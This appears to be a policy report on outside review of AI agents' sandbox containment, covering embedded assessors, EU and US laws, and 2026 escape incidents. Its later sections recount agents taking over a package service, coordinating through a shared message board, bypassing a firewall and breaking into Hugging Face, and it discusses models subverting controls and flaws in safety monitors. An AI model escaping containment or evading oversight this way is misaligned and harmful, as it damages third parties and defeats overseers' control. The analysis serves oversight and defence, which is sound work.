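| Testing the configuration | The live settings and permission to attack them | On this date the settings matched the document and these attempts to escape failed | METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring |
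| Attesting that procedures were followed | Launch records, signed approvals, written objections and interviews | The company obeyed its own rules for these launches | OpenAI has said it wants this |
| Holding a veto | A contract or law that makes the launch depend on approval | The run may start | No published arrangement appears to include one |

Document review has the longest history. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside experts reviewed the company's method for estimating how dangerous gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, could become if someone retrained it for harm. The experiments needed more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have, so the experts examined the methods and results over several weeks and made recommendations. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. The same procedure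 would work for a containment specification, but the outsider should also see the final version before signing it.

The best precedent for outside testing is a pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had deep access to internal code and documentation, and found new vulnerabilities. They examined the monitors, which are only one part of containment. OpenAI later said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. An outside signature should cover the repaired system, so a reviewer would need to come back to check the repairs.

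OpenAI's own principles go further than its agreements so far. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants outsiders to judge safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release, and to check whether teams followed the conditions in them. It also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls. These proposals cover the first three rows of the table. The principles do not include the veto. They also give laboratories time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use.

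Government institutes are another source of reviewers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes voluntary agreements with the British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the two institutes before release have found problems that developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders can spot problems, but it concerns models more than sandboxes. Companies can also withdraw from voluntary testing.

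### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names the four organisations that will work inside the company. thezvi describes the terms in detail.

| Assessor | Assignment | Extent | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
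| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitors, awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Findings, except those about models that only OpenAI uses |
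| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Some lessons and findings, although the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four has the job of checking an agent's sandbox settings against a specification. Apollo Research comes closest to addressing whether a specification is adequate. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests didn't find it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer of a containment specification would want to know all of this before accepting the section on capability assumptions. But a model that isn't trying to subvert anyone could still break a package mirror because it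 is trying hard to finish a test.

Thezvi complains that none of the assignments covers the procedural role of checking whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce plans a second visit to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would cover part of that role.

Apollo's case shows the limits on access most clearly. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine training code, data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because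 an unfavourable network diagram, for example, is nearly always security-sensitive too.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction because it dislikes the conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge for themselves.

A more unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team often opens a port for debugging, Apollo would have to find the change in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report this and explain how it limited the conclusions.

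The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an informal remark can be wrong, and Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors. But a containment reviewer often learns of a workaround from the person who uses it. A reviewer with access to the live settings and their full history could confirm that person's account without asking the company's permission. If the reviewer lacks that access, the rule gives the developer considerable control over what the public learns.

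Even so, these terms are better than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier. Its 2025 contract excerpts required written approval before an assessor published anything, and classed both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. An assessor might have had to ask permission to reveal that it had refused to sign the specification. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the new agreement.

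### Access like an employee's

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The main dispute about the November terms became whether they keep that promise.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, calls the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the July escape, so he knows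 the subject, but he is also in a dispute with his former employer.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams. It also points out that OpenAI describes METR's assignment as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

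Both descriptions can be accurate, because access can be deep in one place and absent elsewhere. But employees don't normally need approval to talk to their colleagues, and two of the assessors don't claim to have what Altman promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a report from a small outlet, Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and Transluce said its pilot didn't offer employee-level access. The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. thezvi agrees with them but is still glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it.

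A reviewer with an account and access to the gateway can check in an afternoon that it blocks outside addresses. Signing for the whole specification takes much more access, because the reviewer needs to know about undocumented exceptions, and the only trace of one may be a message between two engineers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the failures behind the July escape, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point seems plainly correct for containment, because the sandbox is separate from the model and nobody can inspect it by testing the model alone.

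Restricted access creates a danger of its own, because people may take a narrow review for a broad one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a specification has a serious flaw, and an outsider would find such a flaw with probability *d*. If the outsider reports nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

0.2(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.2*d*).

| Outsider's access | Chance of finding a flaw (*d*) | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
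|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant | 60% | 9% |
| Only where half of the flaws lie | 30% | 15% |
| Only where the company knows there are none | 0% | 20% |

The numbers are made up, but the last row holds for any starting figure. If the company steers the reviewer away from every weak spot, a clean report contains no information, and it may do harm if it leads the company to relax. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the related mistake of checking one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

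The best reply to this objection is to publish the review's limits beside its result. METR did so for Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's summary covers whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly doesn't assess its alignment. A containment signature could likewise come with a list of the machines the outsider tested, the routes they tried and the requests the company refused. Busy readers may still notice only that somebody independent signed, so an outsider with too little access should decline to sign and say why in public.

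### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators but chose a very different kind of organisation. Its first is the consulting company Accenture, with its AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including watching training, speaking to staff and examining how the company builds and deploys models.

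Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which evaluators object to anyone taking on this role while doing other substantial business with the same laboratory. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard. Its consultants also earn money by helping customers use Anthropic's models, so a harsh report could cost it much more than the next evaluation contract.

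Accenture still has some advantages as a reviewer. It can supply more people than a small nonprofit can, and it could survive losing Anthropic as a client, while an evaluator with only two or three clients might not. Anthropic accepts that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. For a containment specification, a large firm could check the live settings, which is mostly a factual question, and someone with no business partnership to protect could judge whether the specification is adequate.

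The letter's test is also useful for OpenAI's assessors. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence. But thezvi also thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work, and an organisation whose main task is to help a company debug its training isn't well placed to certify the result.

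Working without a fee doesn't guarantee an assessor's independence. METR assessed Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Paid or unpaid, an assessor who hopes for another invitation may be cautious, because access is valuable even without a fee.

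Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A signed containment record could include the disclosure beside the signer's role, so that anyone relying on the signature would see who paid for it.

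### Strangers in the building

Companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, especially if they work for several laboratories. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI, whose staff accompanied them on site. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

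This meets most of the objection about secrecy, but it makes the review less transparent. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They expect more openness next time. It would be better to keep the network layout secret but publicly note each redaction, since an attacker would learn very little from "OpenAI removed two paragraphs about the gateway."

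Evaluators will remember what they saw at the company, even if their laptops stay there. Only confidentiality agreements and waiting periods can protect that information, and companies already depend on both whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor.

Attackers could also break into the outside reviewer's account or steal the reviewer's signing key. The account should therefore be read-only. A stolen key shouldn't be enough to start an agent, provided that someone inside the company must also sign. Testing is riskier because it involves attempting real escapes. The company's own engineers can run the tests while the reviewer chooses them and watches the results, which keeps the reviewer's tools off the company's network.

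### The outsider's name on the record

If an agent escapes from a sandbox that an outside firm approved, the developer can blame the firm, and the firm can say the developer didn't show it everything. Outside review may also help the developer legally. Brundage and colleagues say developers could benefit from using an audit as evidence in court. A victim might not see that as a benefit if the signature helps persuade a judge that the company was careful enough.

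The claim field in the signed record can separate the two signers' responsibilities in one sentence. The outsider answers for carelessness or dishonesty in the claim it signed, while the developer signs for the remaining risk and stays liable for what the agent does, as if nobody else had signed. But a contract between the two can't control how a court treats a third party, so a victim's protection would ultimately depend on the law. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

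The hardest choice is whether the outsider should be able to stop a run. In their published demands, the evaluators mostly ask for access and the freedom to publish, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Publication gives an evaluator some influence, but it works slowly. Apollo's reports will come out of a four-month project, while the coding agent's test lasts 12 hours.

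A limited veto would fit the template arrangement. The developer couldn't start any run under a new template until an outsider had signed it, and live runs would stop if the outsider later withdrew the signature. Under a signed template, the company could launch runs whenever its own reviewers agreed, so the outsider wouldn't hold up daily work. In an emergency, such as the need for an urgent security patch, a named executive could overrule a refusal, provided the outsider was free to announce the override the same day.

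Requiring an outside signature still gives a lot of power to someone who might be wrong and might have a rival laboratory as a client. A company could reasonably require one only for runs like the coding agent's test, where a mistake would mostly hurt people outside the company.

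## What laws and voluntary agreements require

No law or voluntary agreement appears to mention a containment specification or give an outside reviewer a veto over one. But several require someone other than the developer to examine something related, such as the model, the company's records or its monitoring.

| Instrument | Who reviews | What they review | Approval needed beforehand? | Takes effect |
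|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | The developer | Its own documents and quality system | Yes, the developer's own | December 2027 for most uses |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | A notified body | The same, with extra tests if needed | Yes, the notified body's | December 2027 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Severe risks from the model | No | August 2025; EU enforcement from August 2026 |
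| California SB 53 | The developer | Risks and safeguards, under its own framework | No | January 2026 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies chosen by the state | Models whose developers apply | No, certification is optional | 2025 bill, outcome unconfirmed |
| California AB 1405, 2025 text | Auditors on a state register | Whatever the audit covers | No | 2025 bill, outcome unconfirmed |
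| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly | Mainly whether the developer follows its own framework | No | Audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Risks and safeguards, under its own framework | No | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | No | September 2026, not enforceable |
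| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided, perhaps accredited auditors | Safety commitments, and models before release | Undecided | Planned for early 2027 |
| Amodei's outline for a US law | Government agencies or licensed testers | Models, including those in internal use | Authorities could block a model | Proposal |
| OpenAI's two principles | Not stated | Safeguards at each capability threshold | Proof of safeguards, but to whom is open | Proposal |
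| Australia's plan | Independent evaluators | Models | Not stated | No date set |

### Following a policy and having a good one

Many of these laws and agreements check whether a company does what it said it would do, which is different from checking whether an agent's containment is good enough.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a safety engineer to approve every cybersecurity test and limits agents to approved routes out of the sandbox. The developer would pass an audit of the coding agent that may reach only a package mirror if the engineer's approval was on file and the gateway allowed nothing but the mirror, even though the mirror is still connected to the internet. A team that used a mirror with no internet connection but forgot to ask for approval would fail, even though its sandbox was safer.

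Compliance audits are still useful because they can expose a company that publishes a strict policy and ignores it. They also don't need an agreed standard for containment, since auditors measure the company against its own policy. That probably makes them easier to require by law.

A yearly audit could still miss many dangerous changes. A busy laboratory might make 10,400 changes in a year. If 20 of them opened a dangerous route, an auditor who checked 200 changes at random would have about a 32% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The average change would also be six months old by the time of the audit.

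### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on who certifies what. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk, mostly by their purpose, and requires a conformity assessment before a company sells one or puts it into service.

Under Annex VI of the EU AI Act (internal control), the developer does the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, which include risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. Someone then signs a declaration of conformity that gives their name and job, and the developer keeps it for ten years. EU legislators chose this form of self-certification for most high-risk uses.

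Annex VII assigns the assessment to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. The notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and it can demand more tests or run its own. It can access the training data where relevant and, if nothing else settles whether the system complies, the model itself. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the developer periodically, and the developer needs its approval for changes that might affect compliance.

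| High-risk system | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the developer has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the developer hasn't fully applied them | Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
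| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, which may involve a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, set these dates. It postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year for the listed uses and by one year for products.

Neither route would cover the coding agent's test. Attacking practice software isn't among the listed uses, and the Act exempts most research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. An agent that sorted job applications would count as high-risk, but its developer could certify it alone. Even then, the Act's cybersecurity requirement mainly addresses tampering by outsiders, while containment also has to protect outsiders from the system.

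The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An outside reviewer who signed a containment template could apply the same rule to later versions.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and their developers can use a voluntary code of practice from 2025 to show that they comply. For the most capable models, companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate severe risks, in addition to running their own tests.

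The promise has two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The evaluators report what they find but don't approve the release, and the company doesn't have to wait for officials to approve its report.

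OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company follows both the code and California's SB 53. The framework makes the use of outside experts optional, which is weaker than the code's general promise. But it is a short summary, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI breaks the code.

OpenAI lists sandboxing, with outbound access restricted by default, among its protections against insider threats. It also says that outsiders help check its security controls through penetration tests and established audits such as SOC 2 Type II. But a SOC 2 audit mostly tests controls that the company has described, and a penetration tester usually tries to break in. A containment test needs an attacker as capable as the agent, who starts inside the sandbox and tries to get out.

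### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and how it handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The law doesn't require the company to hire outside assessors. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

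SB 53 mainly concerns the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply without publishing any plan for an agent that breaks into one company and copies files. But the law forbids false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised that a peer reviewer would sign every containment specification, the company could be fined for falsely claiming to have kept that promise.

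New York's RAISE Act also relies on a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency bills. The Illinois audit fits that description because it appears mainly to test whether a developer follows its own published framework. The auditor might well look at containment if the framework promises something specific about it, but would have very little to check if the framework promised only "appropriate isolation".

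Two other California bills were meant to increase the supply of reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It might also have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

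The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct and independence, but it wouldn't have required any developer to hire an auditor. Later amendments may have changed both bills.

### One page from the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document that followed growing calls for regulation, and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

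The Accord comes closer to containment than most of the laws. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main commitments. Each company will have controls to ensure its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and an internal team to confirm the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A committee of independent directors will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

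The phrase "as intended" considerably limits the outside auditor's job, because the company decides what it intends. The coding agent's gateway works as intended when it lets the agent connect to a mirror that has internet access. An auditor who read the Accord narrowly would confirm that and stop. One who read it broadly could point out that the company intends to keep the agent offline and that the mirror might give it a way online. The quoted text doesn't make clear which reading is right.

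Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method either, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. The Accord isn't law, so ignoring it wouldn't in itself be illegal. But if a company falsely claimed in public to have met its commitments, consumer protection law might apply, as it does to other false claims by businesses.

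The Accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing the November embedded assessments, according to ITPro. The Accord also raises the possibility of eventually turning its four layers into law. Legislators who did that would need to add a duty to judge whether the controls are adequate as well as whether they work.

### A standards body that the companies would run

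Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might supply the missing standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the body's planned work. The body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and spell out what the laboratories' existing voluntary promises mean in practice. It would also accredit auditors, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody knows who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. A common test for sandboxes would be just as useful, but none appears in the reported plans.

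Much was still undecided in September, including whether the body would test models itself and how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The organisers were considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers, but hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. METR already assesses OpenAI and would be an obvious candidate for accreditation, so Barnes would have to stay out of some decisions. Christiano would have to stay out of any decision involving OpenAI.

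*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model for this body is FINRA, the private organization that oversees American brokers. But FINRA works under a government regulator, most brokers have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A voluntary body without government oversight could refuse to accredit an auditor, but it would have little power over a laboratory that left.

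The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch probably won't cover Meta at first. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. But four days after that report, he signed an Accord that commits its members to meet and agree on standards.

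Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree on how to develop products can look like a cartel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for a narrow exemption covering safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of the idea and warned that it could look like an attempt to keep competitors out. His concern is reasonable for any standard that three market leaders write for themselves. A containment standard would probably harm competition less than a standard for model capability, because a small company can cheaply build a mirror with no internet connection.

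### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. He had already called in June for compulsory testing, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

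The November outline goes further by covering work inside the company. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would require developers to assess the risks of internal training and use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. The authorities could block training or deployment in some circumstances, for instance if a model's abilities passed a set limit and its safeguards hadn't kept up.

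This change is important for containment because a rule that applies only at release comes too late for an agent that escapes during a test. However, the tests still examine models rather than sandboxes. The embedded evaluators would be better placed to examine containment if the law required them to do so and required someone to act on their findings.

Amodei also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Either period would leave time for an outside review of the containment template for that work, if two people could finish the review in a week. The wait wouldn't help with escapes during training, because they would already have happened, and it wouldn't delay a cybersecurity test like the coding agent's.

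Under his plan, developers would remain liable for harm even if they followed every new rule. That is better for victims than SB 813's approach, because an outsider's approval wouldn't protect developers in court. States could also set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how any such law turns out, and Ferguson's worry about established companies writing the rules applies here too. Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a congressman who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

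Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a shorter proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its other principle, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The company concedes that applying shared standards will take "some degree of judgment" but doesn't say whose. InfoCom reports that OpenAI leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Under this proposal, a developer could judge for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

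OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity would be a poor trigger for reviewing a sandbox because an agent's ability to break a mirror depends heavily on reasoning and tools, and could improve a great deal while the score stayed the same.

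### Plans from other lawmakers

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that California's newest proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. If the monitors could order a shutdown, California would have something close to an outside veto over a live run. In Congress, Lori Trahan has updated her FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum for AI safety rules and to count self-improving AI as a source of catastrophic risk.

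Australia announced its plan on 10 November, the day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment, and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce both duties. The security duty could easily cover a sandbox, but the evaluation duty, as announced, covers only models. Draft legislation could close that gap with a few words about the environments in which agents run. The government hasn't yet published a draft, a start date or the thresholds that would decide which companies the law covers.

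### Two states in court

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the case was only weeks old at the start of December. States sometimes settle such suits on the condition that the company accepts an outside monitor, so the case could lead to independent review even without a new law.

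Florida has asked for much more. In late September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. According to thezvi, the state argues in its motion that OpenAI's own warnings about extinction justify the halt. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The request is part of a continuing child safety lawsuit (TLT, 2026), and the state was still seeking the restrictions in October. The court does not appear to have ruled on them.

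If a court granted the order, outside approval would become a condition of development for the first time. The judge would then have to decide who could give it and what they should examine. Guardrails that protect children from a chatbot have little to do with an agent's firewall, so OpenAI might satisfy the order without anyone outside the company reading a containment specification.

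## Would a separate reviewer have caught the containment failures of 2026?

The escapes behind these laws and lawsuits are the best available evidence of what a separate reviewer might have found. For each one, we can compare the intended limit with the configuration that ran, then judge whether the fault was visible on paper, only in a test, or in neither. These judgments probably overstate what a reviewer would have caught, because we already know where the fault was.

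| Incident | Intended limit | Actual configuration | Where a reviewer could have seen the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Package installation only, through an internal service | The service could fetch from the internet, and unknown flaws let agents direct it | The connection on paper; the flaws in neither |
| Tests linked to Irregular, found in July | No internet access | Open internet access | Only in a test |
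| Invented target in an Irregular test | A fictional company | The name matched a real domain | On paper, with a quick search |
| AISI's cyber tests, July | Internet access for downloading tools | Internet access for almost any purpose | On paper |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Approved destinations only | A name-lookup service gave the model a way out | Only in a test |

### The package service at OpenAI

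OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that agents were meant to use the network only to install packages, through an internal service that stood in for the public registries. The invented coding agent and its mirror have almost the same layout.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a service the agents could reach, a copy of the commercial package server Artifactory with its own connection to the internet. Many research jobs logged in to it with one shared credential, which let agents write files as well as download packages. With that access, agents that were supposed to work separately could leave notes for each other without exploiting a flaw, and the notes grew into a message board.

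A reviewer with a network diagram could have seen that the service connected to both the agents and the internet. She could have discovered the message board problem by writing a file from one sandbox and looking for it from another. Neither check would have revealed the unknown flaws that agents used to send their own requests through the service. On 9 July the ordinary firewall correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent went through the service instead.

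It is less clear whether she would have objected to the connection. It is normal engineering practice for package mirrors to fetch from the internet, and OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A reviewer with the same understanding would probably have signed the specification. A reviewer who asked what would happen if an agent took over the service could have refused without knowing about any particular flaw. OpenAI eventually removed the service from that research environment altogether, which didn't require knowing about the flaws either.

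The test's creators had also warned in writing that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. An agent that can't finish a task by the intended route is more likely to try another, so a containment reviewer should ask which tasks nobody has solved, even if she thinks the quality of the tasks is somebody else's job.

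A routine scan for outdated software could have caught one of the flaws. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine inside OpenAI through an operating system vulnerability that was already public. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and the technical report gives the dates.

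| Date | What staff saw or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the service |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cyber test whose agents were using the service to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
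| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | Agents reached the internet on 8 July through a different flaw |

A separate reviewer would have had her best chance between 5 and 7 July. An agent had just taken over the service, so she would not have had to foresee that possibility herself.

A connectivity test at that point might have misled her. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so if she had made the same attempts that afternoon, she would have recorded a pass. About 35 hours after those attempts, agents got out another way. To stop the restart, she would have had to argue that the rebuilt service still connected the agents to the internet and that blocking the known routes wasn't enough.

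The June alert is evidence against the idea that a second reviewer would solve the problem. Security responders investigated, linked the activity to the test and still advised against stopping it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't recognize the significance of the message board. The people who looked either didn't understand what they saw or didn't tell the right person.

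A rule that automatically cancelled the approval after any breach of the boundary could have helped more than another reviewer's opinion. It would have stopped the run on 27 June, and somebody would have had to justify starting it again. Such a rule would sometimes stop harmless runs, but that disruption would have been small compared with the months of repairs that followed.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

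### Machines that were online by mistake

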